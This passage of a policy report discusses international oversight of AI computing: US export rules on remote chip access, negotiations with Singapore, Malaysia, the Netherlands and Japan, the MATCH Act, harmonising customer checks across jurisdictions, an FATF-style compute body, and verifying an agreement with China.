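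The rule also leaves a gap within the United States. The National Law Review concludes that the text doesn't cover computing rented from an American site, because chips in an American data centre were never exported. American officials can investigate a provider in Virginia more easily than one in Johor, but they have no general scheme for identifying which providers to investigate. BIS's 2024 proposal for checks on foreign cloud customers would have partly filled that gap.

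Even good enforcement would have a drawback. Haishi Li, an economist at Hong Kong University, told Pak that the rule will make advanced chips more expensive for Chinese AI companies and slow their innovation. But Li also said that export controls leave the whole Chinese market to Chinese chip makers. Triolo said that Chinese developers still prefer Nvidia's chips and that domestic makers can't meet demand, though this could start to change in 2027. The rule is therefore likely to restrict China's AI companies most in its first few years.

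BIS has little time to correct the text before the main deadline. Comments close on 19 January 2027, 29 days before existing data centres must hold their licences. Morrison Foerster suggests that companies comment on the threshold and on how BIS adds up computing across sites. BIS could answer the simplest questions in published guidance before the licence deadline, starting with whether separate tenants count together. A full revision will probably take longer. BIS issued its first big set of AI chip controls as an interim rule in October 2022 and published the main revision a year later.

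## Winning other governments' agreement: partners, offers and pressure

A data centre in Johor can comply with the remote-access rule without help from the Malaysian government, because BIS works through the company that supplies the chips. But if the operator's records are false, American officials need Malaysian customs officers to trace the shipment and Malaysian police to get them into the building. The United States is in an even weaker position with chip-making machines, because a Dutch manufacturer can sell them directly to a Chinese factory without involving an American exporter.

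Officials who want other governments' help have to list the countries that matter, learn what each one wants, choose an offer, agree on who does the checking, and decide what happens if a government refuses. They should settle the last point privately before talks begin, because a threat improvised after a refusal is hard to believe.

### Which countries matter, and what they want

In 2023, Egan and Heim recommended approaching Europe, Japan and other like-minded countries, because Europe had about a quarter of all data centres and Japan had leading supercomputers. They cited an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide with a capacity above 10 megawatts, enough at the time for a large training run. Only a minority of these held AI chips, and nobody knew exactly how many.

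That list leaves out some of the countries that matter most today, including Malaysia and Singapore. Malaysia's data centres have grown enormously since then. Nvidia attributed 22 per cent of its chip revenue to Singapore, but only 1 per cent of the chips end up in use there, according to HeadTopics' *US Tightens AI Chip Exports to Singapore and Malaysia*. Prime Minister Lawrence Wong says most of the chips go straight to other countries without entering Singapore. Singapore's customs officers therefore never see these chips, but its police can investigate the companies that order them.

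| Role | Examples | What the government can do | What it wants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Makes chips or chip-making tools | Netherlands, Japan, Taiwan, South Korea | License sales and repairs | Control over its own licences, Chinese revenue, help if China retaliates |
| Hosts data centres | Malaysia, United Arab Emirates, Saudi Arabia | Inspect sites, make operators disclose their chips | Chips, investment, freedom to deal with China |
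| Trades or passes on chips | Singapore, Thailand | Investigate front companies and false declarations | A good name, predictable access for honest firms |

A country can have more than one role, and its ministries may want different things. For example, a trade minister might worry about the next data centre, while a home affairs minister might want evidence for an open case.

### Goodwill first, pressure in reserve

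Egan and Heim advised the United States to begin with diplomacy and keep the threat of withholding chips in reserve. They feared that if it acted alone, customers who valued privacy would move to less regulated countries, and the United States would lose some of the market share that gives it influence. Threats are also more likely to get a government to sign an agreement than to carry it out. For example, a customs service that cooperates only under pressure can take months to answer a letter without ever refusing.

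Egan and Heim cite a supporter of the opposite approach, DeepMind co-founder Mustafa Suleyman, who wanted the United States to sell its best chips only to buyers that accepted minimum AI standards. ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* recounts that Washington has usually tightened its controls on chip-making tools first and given the Netherlands and Japan time to follow. Such patience can let allies profit at American companies' expense, and many in Congress think the two countries have taken too long.

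Egan and Heim adapted their argument to each partner. Europe was about to take on the burden of the AI Act, so they would have stressed how little customer checks cost. They would have emphasised security with Japan. The British government wanted light regulation, and Egan and Heim suggested that Microsoft, which already favoured customer checks, could help persuade it.

The European part of this advice needs the most revision. The EU now has compute thresholds, which were not in the draft law that Egan and Heim read, so an American negotiator no longer has to justify counting FLOP. The difficulty is who gets the information. In May 2026 the Dutch government blocked an American takeover of Solvinity, which runs the country's login system for public services, because it feared that US law could be used to reach Dutch data. *Netherlands joins US chip pact while fighting ASML export curbs* (Gore-Langton,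 2026) describes that decision alongside the chip dispute. A scheme that sent European customers' files to Washington would raise the same fear, even if it cost little.

Japan still regulates AI lightly, and its 2025 AI law has no penalties. But Japan has more reason to care about security than it did in 2023 because of a trade dispute with China, which began over a remark by Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi about defending Taiwan. In January 2026 China banned exports to Japan of goods with both civilian and military uses if they were intended for military use. The ban could affect an estimated 40 per cent of Chinese exports to Japan, according to Mint's *Xi Is Testing Japan’s Ties With Trump by Escalating Trade Battle*. In September China began demanding deposits of up to 99.2 per cent on imports of a Japanese chemical used to make chips, according to the Associated Press' *Japan protests as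 China slaps new measures against its exports* (2026).

These measures strengthen the security argument in Tokyo, but they also show what Japan risks by joining another set of controls. Ryo Sahashi, a professor at the University of Tokyo, told Bloomberg in January that Japan could no longer deal with China through Washington, because American relations with Beijing were fairly good. Japan would probably value a promise of American support if China retaliates more than another explanation of the threat.

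The advice on Britain has held up best. Britain still has no general AI law, so keeping the burden small remains sensible. It has also joined Pax Silica, an American-led group that coordinates chip and AI supply chains to reduce reliance on China.

### Ranking countries

The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 sorted countries into three groups. The United States and 18 partners, including Japan, Taiwan and the Netherlands, could buy chips almost freely. China, Russia and other countries under arms embargoes could buy practically none. Each of the remaining countries, about 120 in all, got a quota of 790 million TPP (total processing performance) through 2027, or about 50,000 H100s. A government could double its quota by signing a security agreement with the United States, and a company could earn a separate, larger allowance by meeting security standards.

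This let every government read the same text and see what it would have to do to get more chips. But the ranking offended countries that thought of themselves as close allies. Ten of the EU's 27 members were in the top group and the other 17, including Poland and Portugal, were in the middle one, although goods move freely within the EU. Israel, Switzerland and Singapore were also in the middle group. The European Commission objected on the day the rule came out.

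BIS abandoned the rule in May 2025, two days before most of its requirements would have started. Nobody found out whether governments would have signed agreements to double their quotas, so the rule's failure is better evidence about its politics than about whether ranking countries can work. American rules still sort countries by whether buyers there need a licence for advanced chips. Publishing what a country must do for its buyers to stop needing a licence would restore the best feature of the old rule.

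### Bargaining with one government at a time

After dropping the ranking, the Trump administration negotiated with individual governments. In May 2025 it announced a partnership with the United Arab Emirates that included a five-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi. The UAE agreed to bring its security rules closer to American ones and to guard against diversion. It also promised to finance data centres in the United States at least as large as those it built at home.

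In November 2025 the Commerce Department allowed G42, an Emirati company, and Humain, a Saudi one, to each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips if they met security and reporting requirements. If each GB300 counts as one B300, each company's limit is about 1.9 billion TPP, more than twice the basic quota the AI Diffusion Rule would have given a whole country.

Unlike the ranking, these bargains gave each government part of what it wanted and left Washington some leverage for later, since Emirati buyers without BIS approval still need licences. But Washington and Abu Dhabi have not published the detailed security terms, so outsiders can't judge how strict they are. Because the UAE also promised investment, other countries may conclude that money mattered more than safeguards.

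In July 2025, under American pressure over smuggling, Malaysia began requiring 30 days' notice from anyone who exported American AI chips or moved them through the country. That October it signed a trade agreement with the United States in which it promised to cooperate on export controls and to keep its companies from undermining American ones. Thirteen months later, BIS still put Malaysia on the list of countries that need a licence. BIS may have had good reasons, given the smuggling cases, but other governments will have noticed that a promise of cooperation did not secure Malaysia's access to chips.

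Through Pax Silica, launched in December 2025, the United States is trying to turn such bargains into a group of members. The Netherlands and the European Commission joined on 23 June 2026. A government gives up little by joining and takes on few commitments. Singapore signed at the launch but still became subject to the new licence requirement. The Dutch trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, signed during a trip to Washington whose main purpose was to argue against a bill on Dutch exports.

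### Imposing controls from abroad

That bill, the Match Act, concerns the machines that make chips. It matters for compute oversight because American leverage over data centres depends on China being unable to make enough good chips of its own. The machines most in dispute are ASML's deep-ultraviolet (DUV) immersion scanners, which print circuit patterns onto silicon by shining light through a thin layer of water. The Chinese manufacturer SMIC uses such scanners to make fairly advanced chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip the DoC of chip-export discretion*.

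The United States bans its own toolmakers from repairing machines in China's advanced factories. ChinaTalk reports that Dutch and Japanese companies are still allowed to, even for some machines they can no longer sell there. American firms see this as unfair, since servicing can bring in up to a quarter of a toolmaker's income. Their rivals' servicing also weakens the controls, because the machines need constant adjustment and new parts.

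Under the MATCH Act, American officials first ask the allies to adopt matching controls. If an ally misses the deadline, the Commerce Department applies American controls to that country's companies. The two versions from April 2026 set different deadlines, counted from the day the bill becomes law. The table compares the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (2026) with the U.S. Senate's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act* (2026).

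| Step | House committee text | Senate bill as introduced |
|---|---|---|
| Talks with allies begin | Day 0 | Day 0 |
| Officials list the machines and factories | Day 90 | Day 60 |
| Officials tell Congress how the talks are going | Day 120 | Day 90 |
| Deadline for allies | Day 240 | Day 150 |
| Latest deadline with an extension | Day 300 | Day 240 |

An ally gets the extension only if it is already taking concrete steps towards its own controls. Its rules can differ from the American text as long as they have the same practical effect. The Commerce Department may lift the American controls once the ally has such rules, but must restore them within 60 days of finding that the ally has seriously weakened its rules. The House version would expire after five years.

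Both texts cover foreign products with any American content, and products containing chips that were presumably designed or made with American technology. Almost any modern machine contains such a chip. The House text would also have BIS write to the heads of foreign toolmakers to explain their new obligations and the penalties.

The procedure is better than an immediate ban because it gives allies time, a clear standard and a way out. Its weakest part is what it offers them in return. The Senate text calls an agreement supported by "positive incentives" the best and most sustainable path, but neither version provides money or market access for those incentives. In the House version, officials do not report which extra incentives they need until day 120, halfway to the deadline.

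As of 5 December 2026 the Match Act is not law. Like the Chip Security Act, it is due to go into the final defence bill, whose text Congress has not yet released. Eastland reports that the bill still requires talks with allies before American controls apply, but that negotiators have replaced an outright ban on servicing restricted machines with a requirement that toolmakers get American permission. The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* reported in November that the administration had given technical advice on the bill without endorsing it.

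### The Dutch and Japanese responses

The Dutch government rejected the bill in November, calling its reach into other countries unacceptable, according to IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026). China provided 33 per cent of ASML's €32.7 billion revenue in 2025, but the company expects that share to fall to about 20 per cent this year. ASML's finance chief estimated that a full ban on servicing would cut total revenue by 14 to 15 per cent.

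Sjoerdsma also rejected the softer version on 4 December and said the Netherlands would look for ways to resist the law if Congress passed it, according to tradingcenter.it's *ASML, l'Olanda respinge il compromesso USA sul MATCH Act*, which relays Bloomberg. The same day, Prime Minister Rob Jetten said that the cabinet had written to Congress. American chip makers also depend on ASML's machines. Jetten would not say whether the Netherlands might use the company's position as leverage, but he ruled nothing out, Omroep Brabant's *Ook kabinet stuurt Amerikanen brandbrief over beperkingen ASML* reports.

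Other Europeans have supported the Dutch. The EU's trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, said that controls between allies "must be agreed, not imposed", and France's trade minister said that all the EU's instruments remained available. Global Times' *US bid to extend China tech curbs comes at allies’ expense* collects these statements. The newspaper belongs to the Chinese Communist Party and has good reason to emphasize the dispute, but it takes most of the statements from Reuters and Bloomberg.

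An earlier dispute suggests how this one could end. In October 2023 the United States began restricting two of ASML's older DUV models, citing some American parts in them. Dutch members of parliament asked what this meant for Dutch sovereignty, and ASML struggled to get licences from two governments. In September 2024 the Netherlands adopted the American wording in its own licence requirement for the same machines, in effect taking licensing decisions back from Washington, according to tportal's *Nizozemska od SAD-a preuzima kontrolu izvoza strojeva za proizvodnju čipova*.

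American pressure worked within a year, but the Dutch government regained control over its own licences. It still says it prefers to license sales case by case. Both sides might accept a Dutch licence for servicing, with an agreed standard for refusing it. The compromise in Congress offers a licence from Washington instead, which reduces ASML's losses but doesn't address the main Dutch objection.

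Japan has been much quieter. Tom's Hardware reported in April that Japan had declined to comment publicly on the bill. Tokyo Electron and Nikon also sell equipment to China, so Japan probably does care about the bill. It may prefer to negotiate in private because it is already in a trade dispute with China and the Dutch are making many of the same arguments in public.

The Match Act's effect is also uncertain. IO+ reports that without ASML's maintenance, Chinese factories would produce more and more faulty chips within 12 to 18 months. ChinaTalk doubts that the factories would stop working, because most engineers who service ASML's machines in China are Chinese and the factories could hire them. Replacement parts would be harder to find. Two Chinese memory-chip makers have also stockpiled enough DUV machines for three years of expansion, so a ban on new sales would take time to affect them.

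### Southeast Asia after the remote-access rule

The Southeast Asian governments had to respond to a rule that was already final enough to bind their companies. Singapore had not been on the licence list until then. *Singapore presses US on new AI chip export rules* (Stan, 2026) reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had delayed adding it several times, until the scandal over Nvidia and Megaspeed put his department under pressure.

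Within hours of the 16 November announcement, two Singaporean ministries said they were studying the rule, talking to affected companies and asking American officials how it would work. Garekar (2026), in *Singapore studying new US rules on AI chip exports*, quotes their aim of "trusted access for Singapore companies". The digital minister, Josephine Teo, raised this with the US deputy secretary of state and also met Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS. The two governments agreed on 17 November to work out practical arrangements.

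Wong said the same day that Singapore does not enforce other countries' export controls, but that it acts against companies that break its own laws or use the country to get around someone else's. He also said that the government knows exactly how data centres in Singapore deploy their advanced chips, and offered to help American officials check.

This offer is better than it may sound, because a front company that hides where its servers are going will often have made a false declaration, which is a crime in Singapore regardless of American law. Singapore can prosecute that offence without accepting that BIS has any authority there. American officials would get their inspection, but would need Singapore's consent each time.

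Malaysia's position took longer to emerge. The trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, said on 18 November that data centres should comply, and that Malaysia would ask Washington about licences and services to third parties. He said Malaysia would then pass the requirements on to all 117 approved data-centre projects. A week later the second finance minister, Amir Hamzah Azizan, said "We will comply" and that he expected the two sides to find common ground. The Straits Times' *Malaysia talks with US on AI chip curbs, tightens controls* adds that Malaysia promised to tell operators not to host or serve companies the United States had blacklisted.

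On 1 December Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim told parliament that Malaysia would accept American conditions on American companies, but not on companies from China or elsewhere that wanted to invest in Malaysia and make chips for their own markets. He had told President Trump this at a meeting in Manila, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia agrees to US chip export rule for American firms* (2026).

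The conflict with Washington may be smaller than this suggests. Anwar described a condition that chips made in Malaysia by American companies could go only to the United States. The remote-access rule contains no such condition and does not stop a Chinese firm from building a factory in Malaysia. Anwar may have been describing a separate demand in the trade talks or confusing the two. The extent of the conflict will depend on whether Malaysia helps BIS when a Malaysian operator rents American chips to a Chinese tenant without a licence, which Anwar did not address.

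Thailand and Indonesia reacted more mildly. Thailand's vice minister for commerce said the country was "prepared", did not want to be a stop on the route to China, and would look more closely at data centres. Ang (2026), in *Singapore defends status as a ‘trusted business hub’*, reports that Indonesia was reviewing the rule and asking industry about its effects. Indonesia had already given practical help earlier in 2026, when its officials raided Megaspeed's local subsidiary at the FBI's request and found empty server racks.

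None of these four governments refused. They had strong reasons to agree, because their data centres need American chips and BIS could deny licences. Garekar reports that the Commerce Department also said it would watch for countries that tolerate evasion and might restrict their trade more broadly. Waiting for a new president to drop the rule also looks risky, because the AI Overwatch Act, part of the same defence bill, has provisions on remote access.

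The cost of complying appears modest, at least at first. CIMB, a Malaysian bank, estimated that the American restrictions could lower Malaysia's growth in 2027 by up to 0.19 percentage points, which would reduce growth of 5 per cent to about 4.8 per cent. This worst case assumes that data centres suffer six months of disruption and developers postpone a quarter of the capacity under construction. A lasting loss of investors could cost more, because data centres and cloud projects made up over a third of the investment Malaysia approved in the first nine months of 2026.

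Washington could have offered these governments evidence while giving up little. Singapore's home affairs ministry says American investigators did little to help its own inquiry despite repeated requests. Johari said that Malaysia had received no proof that tenants had re-exported chips, and that it needed names and shipping documents before it could act. Some evidence must stay secret while prosecutors build a case, but serial numbers and shipping records would often be enough for a customs officer to start looking. An agreement on who carries out checks should therefore specify what evidence the Americans will share, and how quickly, as well as which sites the host will open to inspection.

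### Three objections and the American replies

The Dutch and Southeast Asian governments raise different sovereignty objections. Singapore says it won't enforce foreign law, while the Netherlands objects to Washington controlling a Dutch company. The United States replies that a country may set conditions on its own technology, and BIS says the remote-access rule only stops companies from using third countries to get around existing restrictions. This argument is fairly convincing for an Nvidia chip that a company in Johor wants to buy next year, but much weaker for a Dutch machine that falls under American law because of one component.

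Favouring American cloud companies is harder to defend. Garekar describes a two-tier system in Singapore, in which Amazon, Microsoft and Google are exempt from the new country licence while local operators have to apply for one. American officials can reply that they are able to question and punish an American parent company directly, and that the exemption depends on monthly reports from the supplier. That is a good reason to trust a company that BIS can supervise, but it doesn't justify excluding a Singaporean company willing to accept the same supervision. BIS could open the exemption to any operator that submits the same reports and allows surprise inspections. This would also give Singapore's companies the "trusted access" that its ministers keep asking for.

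The third objection is that restrictions push buyers towards Chinese chips and help China's own toolmakers. In May 2025, for example, a Malaysian deputy minister announced a national AI project using Huawei chips, though the ministry soon withdrew the statement. Washington has responded with a threat and an offer. BIS warned companies in May that using Huawei's AI chips could violate American export controls, and in July President Trump ordered a programme to promote exports of complete American AI systems, from chips to software.

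For now, the shortage of good Chinese chips is probably a better answer than either. With chip-making tools, the risk differs by type. According to ChinaTalk, Chinese etching and thin-film deposition machines are at or near the standard that advanced chips require, so cutting off Japanese suppliers could speed up a switch that is already possible. China is much further behind in scanners, and controls on those are likely to last longer.

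### Companies as advocates

Egan and Heim wanted Microsoft to make the case for customer checks to other governments, and a multinational can do this well. Its engineers can explain what a check involves, and a foreign ministry may believe a company that already carries one out. Microsoft also helped bring about a security agreement when it invested $1.5 billion in G42 in April 2024. The deal came with security assurances to the American and Emirati governments, and G42 had moved to cut its ties with Chinese suppliers.

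But Microsoft gained a large customer in the Gulf from that deal, and its interests don't always match Washington's. In February 2025 its president, Brad Smith, publicly urged the Trump administration to drop the AI Diffusion Rule's limits on middle-tier countries, warning that those countries would turn to China. That may have been good advice, but the limits would also have restricted where Microsoft could build. An American cloud company that promotes the remote-access rule in Singapore would have a similar conflict of interest, because the rule would burden local competitors more.

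Companies can also argue the other side's case in Washington. A data-centre investor that wants its chips delivered on time will lobby on the host country's behalf, even if nobody asks it to. Nvidia was among the strongest opponents in Washington of limits on Chinese companies' use of chips abroad, according to The Korea Times, citing The Information. Anwar told parliament that Malaysia's task in the negotiations was to "leverage the role of American companies themselves", and mentioned a $15 billion project by Google.

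A negotiator should use companies to explain and demonstrate a check, but not to deliver the government's offer. Before a company speaks to a foreign ministry, it should disclose what it would gain from the proposed rule. The ministry should also hear from a local operator, which would have to do the same checks without the compliance staff that a company like Microsoft has.

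## Making national rules compatible: common standards, mutual recognition and rivals

Governments that agree to oversee compute still have to write their own laws, which may be incompatible. The laws can differ and still be compatible if a provider can obey all of them at once and officials in one country can use the information that officials in another have collected. This requires the same units of measurement, similar thresholds, customer checks that establish the same facts, records in a common format, and an agreed way to settle conflicts of law.

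### One provider under three sets of rules

Halyard, a hypothetical cloud company based in Virginia, has data centres there and in Frankfurt and Singapore. A customer registered in Munich, with a parent company in Shanghai, wants 600 H100s at each site for a year to train one model.

The US remote-access rule counts the chips that a Chinese-owned customer can use abroad. The 600 chips in Frankfurt total 9.5 million TPP, under the limit of 12 million. If Halyard has linked its Frankfurt and Singapore sites, they count together as 19 million TPP and Halyard needs a licence. The 600 chips in Virginia apparently don't count, because nobody exported them.

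The EU counts the total computing that goes into the model, wherever the chips are. At 40 per cent utilisation, 1,800 H100s perform about 2.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP in a year, so the model would cross the AI Act's systemic-risk threshold after a little over five months. The customer, not Halyard, would then have to notify the EU. Singapore doesn't enforce the American rule, but would prosecute anyone who made a false declaration about the hardware.

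If BIS refuses the licence, Halyard could offer the customer all 1,800 chips in Virginia. That would be legal under the National Law Review's interpretation of the rule. The Chinese-owned customer would then be training its model in the United States, where Halyard has no general duty to find out who owns its customers.

| Conflict | Halyard's problem | Shared minimum |
|---|---|---|
| Units | One order is 9.5 million TPP, 19 million TPP or 2.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP | Chip type, number and hours, with one official conversion into TPP and FLOP |
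| Sites | Washington leaves out Virginia, Brussels counts every site | All the provider's sites, wherever they are |
| Owners | Washington asks where the ultimate parent is based, while a bank-style check looks for individual owners | The parent's country, plus everyone who controls the company or owns at least 25 per cent |
| Records | Each authority wants different fields for a different period | One short record, kept for one agreed period |
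| Access | BIS may want a file that European law protects | An agreed recipient, and a list of facts it may pass on |

Small differences in wording can change who a rule covers. American bank rules cover someone who owns exactly 25 per cent of a company, but the EU's current directive covers only people who own more. The EU will switch to "25 per cent or more" in July 2027.

To identify companies, governments could use the legal entity identifier, a 20-character code that the G20 countries backed after the 2008 financial crisis. Two providers could then recognise the same customer even if it had registered under different national numbers. The code's public database also lists parent companies, but a company can decline to name its parent for certain reasons, so providers would still have to check ownership.

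With a shared minimum like this, governments use the same facts but make their own decisions. Washington could still refuse the Munich customer because of its parent company, and Singapore could accept it. The numbers should go in a technical annex that officials can update together without a new law in every country.

A fairly small group of countries could start. *Compute North vs. Compute South*, by Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins, counts the cloud regions (groups of linked data centres) of six large American and Chinese providers in October 2023. Only 30 countries had a region with Nvidia's AI chips, and the United States and China had 49 of the 101 such regions. The count leaves out private clusters and Google's own chips. Membership would soon need revising. In the 2023 count, Malaysia had one region, equipped with a chip from 2017, and the United Arab Emirates had none.

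### Customer data and European law

Halyard's file on the Munich customer contains its directors' passports and home addresses. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, a foreign authority's order alone does not justify handing these over. Halyard would normally need an international agreement or another legal ground. Since September 2025, the EU's Data Act has also required cloud providers to protect non-personal data held in the EU, which may include records of chip use, from unlawful access by foreign governments.

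American law can require the opposite. In a criminal investigation, the CLOUD Act of 2018 lets US authorities with the right court order or warrant demand data that American providers store abroad. Halyard could therefore face an American demand that European law forbids it to meet.

The US and the EU have tried to close this gap before. Heim and colleagues write that the European Court of Justice struck down two successive agreements on commercial data transfers because they failed to protect Europeans' privacy. The third survived a first court challenge in September 2025. But it covers only transfers to American companies that promise certain protections, so regular reports to BIS would need a separate agreement. Europeans have some reason for caution. Heim and colleagues report that in 2022 the US government used its foreign-intelligence powers to order Microsoft to give it access to more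 than 42,000 accounts.

Allison and Triolo warned that a purely American scheme could strengthen Europeans who want security certificates that would keep American cloud companies out of the market. Privacy campaigners would also gain a new argument against the transfer agreement.

Heim and colleagues suggest that the provider report to the government of the allied country where the customer is based, provided that government shares some information with Washington. Under this arrangement, Halyard would send its file to a German authority. The authority would tell BIS how many chips the customer was using and that its parent company was in Shanghai, but would keep the passports in Germany.

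A front company could take advantage of this by registering wherever the authorities are slowest. To prevent that, when Halyard sends the full file to Germany, it could also send a short notice without personal data to the country where the chips are. The agreement should also set a deadline for the German authority to reply, and bar the other governments from punishing a provider that follows the procedure.

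Allison and Triolo suggest having developers report to their own governments. This would be cheaper, and good enough for a well-known laboratory, but it is a poor way to find a hidden owner because it relies on the one party with a reason to lie.

### The Financial Action Task Force as a model

Egan and Heim propose an international body for compute modelled on the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which sets the world's rules against money laundering, as do Heim and colleagues. The G7 countries founded FATF in Paris in 1989, when their main concern was drug money. Less than a year later it issued 40 recommendations, including that banks identify their customers and report suspicious transactions. Each member promises to put the recommendations into its own law, although they are not a treaty. Nine regional bodies have spread them to about 200 countries and territories.

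FATF members review each other. Officials from several countries read a member's laws, visit it, question its police and banks, and write a report grading it on every recommendation. The full FATF then discusses and adopts the report. A country with serious gaps goes on a public "grey list" until it carries out an agreed plan, and the worst cases go on a "black list".

The FATF can't fine anyone, but banks and investors become wary of countries it lists. Kida and Paetzold (2021), in the International Monetary Fund working paper *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows*, estimated that foreign capital inflows fall by an average of 7.6 per cent of GDP after a country is grey-listed.

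The Egmont Group, a network founded in 1995, handles individual cases, which the FATF does not. Its members are national financial intelligence units, the offices that receive banks' suspicious-activity reports, such as FinCEN in the United States. One unit can ask another about a person or company over a secure connection, and the unit that answers decides how the other may use the information.

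A compute scheme should copy this division, because governments may accept common rules long before they trust each other enough to share names. China joined the FATF in 2007, but its financial intelligence unit still did not belong to the Egmont Group when the FATF reviewed the country in 2019.

### Whether the FATF has reduced crime

The FATF has been very good at getting countries to pass laws. Its own *Report on the State of Effectiveness and Compliance with the FATF Standards* (2022) found that 76 per cent of countries had satisfactory laws and procedures, up from 36 per cent in 2012. Countries did much worse on company ownership, which is also the hardest part of a compute check. About half had the necessary laws, and only 9 per cent met the standard for making them work.

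The evidence on whether anti-money-laundering rules reduce crime is discouraging but weak. The United Nations Office on Drugs and Crime estimated in 2011 that authorities seized or froze less than 1 per cent, and probably about 0.2 per cent, of the criminal money flowing through the financial system. Pol (2020), in *Anti-money laundering: The world's least effective policy experiment?*, put the effect on criminals' finances at less than 0.1 per cent and found that compliance cost over 100 times as much as governments recovered. These figures leave out crimes the rules deterred, which nobody has measured well, and the total amount of criminal money is a rough guess.

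*Global Shell Games* (2014) reports an experiment that gives firmer evidence about the checks. Findley, Nielson and Sharman posed as consultants and sent more than 7,400 emails to firms in 182 countries that set up companies for clients. International rules required these firms to identify the real owner. In nearly half of the replies, the firm did not ask for proper identification, and in 22 per cent it asked for none at all. Firms in tax havens, which had been under heavy pressure to comply, followed the rules more often than those in rich countries such as the United States.

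A buyer of smuggled chips needs this kind of company, so a compute body should send fake customers to providers in every member country from its first year and publish what they find. The FATF did not begin systematically grading countries on results as well as laws until 2014, 25 years after its founding.

Poorer countries complain that they had little say in rules they then had to pay to implement. The FATF's first blacklist, published in 2000, named 15 countries and territories, none of which was a member. Sharman argued in *The Money Laundry* (2011) that many developing countries adopted the rules because of outside pressure rather than because they had seen them work. The FATF has since grey-listed some of its own members, including Turkey and South Africa, but most countries still take part only through the regional bodies.

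An American-led compute body could have the same problem, and this time dissatisfied governments could turn to China instead. China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries, mostly in the Global South, at a conference in Shanghai in July 2026, according to Asia Times. Countries that host data centres, such as Malaysia, should have full seats when members write the rules. They may also need help paying for inspectors.

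Heim and colleagues point out a deeper difference from banking, in governments' incentives. Most governments want to stop the organised crime and terrorism that banking rules target, but some could attract investment by being lax about compute. They suggest a club whose members get access to the best chips only if they apply the rules. The club would work only while the United States and its allies stay ahead in chip-making.

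### Mutual recognition and export-control clubs

Under mutual recognition, two governments keep their own rules and accept each other's checks as equivalent. If BIS recognised Singapore's customer checks, Halyard could check the Munich customer once in Singapore and use the result for its American licence.

Mutual recognition can take years to put into practice after governments agree to it. In 1998 the United States and the EU agreed in principle to accept each other's inspections of medicine factories. American officials began doing so only in 2017, after assessing how individual EU countries inspected, and did not finish approving all of them until July 2019. Compute checks are simpler than drug inspections and involve fewer companies, but governments have little experience with them. A front company would also look for the weakest checker whose certificate everyone accepts. Each side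 should therefore be free to repeat a sample of the other's checks and suspend recognition if too many fail.

Members of export-control clubs agree on which goods need a licence, but each country decides on its own sales. The main club for technology with both civilian and military uses is the Wassenaar Arrangement, which dates from 1996 and has 42 members. Every member, including Russia, must consent to changes to its lists. Allison and Triolo called the arrangement "now largely dysfunctional" in 2024.

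Governments have started to coordinate export controls without giving any single country a veto. In September 2024 the US Bureau of Industry and Security introduced controls on quantum computers and some advanced chip-making equipment. In a form of mutual recognition, it waived the licence requirement for many exports to countries with equivalent controls, such as Japan and Britain.

The FATF also decides by consensus. It suspended Russia's membership in February 2023, but by the end of 2025 it had not put Russia on its blacklist, despite repeated requests from Ukraine. A compute body that included both the United States and China would probably find it just as hard to blacklist either of them.

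| Task | Most suitable arrangement | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Set units, record formats and minimum checks | A standards body with peer review, like the FATF | Good laws that nobody applies |
| Spare honest customers repeated checks | Mutual recognition between a few governments | Front companies choose the weakest checker |
| Exchange names and suspicions | A closed network of national offices, like the Egmont Group | Leaks, or use for spying |
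| Decide which chips and tools need a licence | A small group of the countries that make them | Countries outside the group sell substitutes |

A standards body takes time to set up, so mutual recognition between two governments is probably the quickest way to start. Singapore, which has already offered to help with checks, would be a good first partner, and the agreement would give other governments a working text to copy or criticise.

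### What a scheme with China would need

The American rules single out companies with Chinese headquarters or parents, so China could take part only by policing its own companies on Washington's behalf. A scheme for both countries would have to apply the same trigger to everyone, such as the size of a data centre or training run, and American laboratories would then come under Chinese scrutiny. Allison and Triolo thought Beijing would be more likely to accept customer checks as part of a multilateral safety agreement than as a proposal from Washington.

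The United States might not have to drop its export controls first. It signed several nuclear arms agreements with the Soviet Union while it and its allies were restricting technology sales to the Soviet bloc. But China would probably ask for some relief from the controls in return, and it would soon stop welcoming inspectors who spent their time looking for smuggled chips.

Each side would begin by declaring its data centres and chips. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* would cover any cluster more powerful than 16 H100s, because it aims to stop most large-scale AI training. An agreement that only required reports on the largest training runs could set a far higher threshold and would cover far fewer sites.

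Inspectors could compare the declarations with chip makers' production and sales records, but the two will never match perfectly. Suppose a country has the equivalent of a million H100s and the records are accurate to within 5 per cent. They could then be off by up to 50,000 chips, enough to perform 10²⁶ FLOP in about two months at 40 per cent utilisation. A single site with that many H100s would draw more than 60 megawatts, so inspectors would have a good chance of finding it using satellites and electricity records, but many small sites would be harder to find.

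Checks also have to be reciprocal. Under the 1987 treaty banning American and Soviet intermediate-range missiles, American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk for 13 years, and Soviet and later Russian inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. Each side accepted this because it got the same access in return. An AI data centre is more sensitive in one respect, because a thief could carry a trained model out on a few storage drives, so inspectors would need to confirm what the chips were doing without being able to copy the results.

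Neither China nor the United States will simply trust the other's equipment. China already suspects Nvidia's chips of containing back doors, and Washington would be very unlikely to accept a signed report generated by a Huawei chip. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) therefore describes six largely independent layers of verification, so that a country trying to cheat would have to defeat several at once. One layer uses security features inside the chips, two use separate monitoring devices attached to them, and three rely on people, for example through whistleblower programmes.

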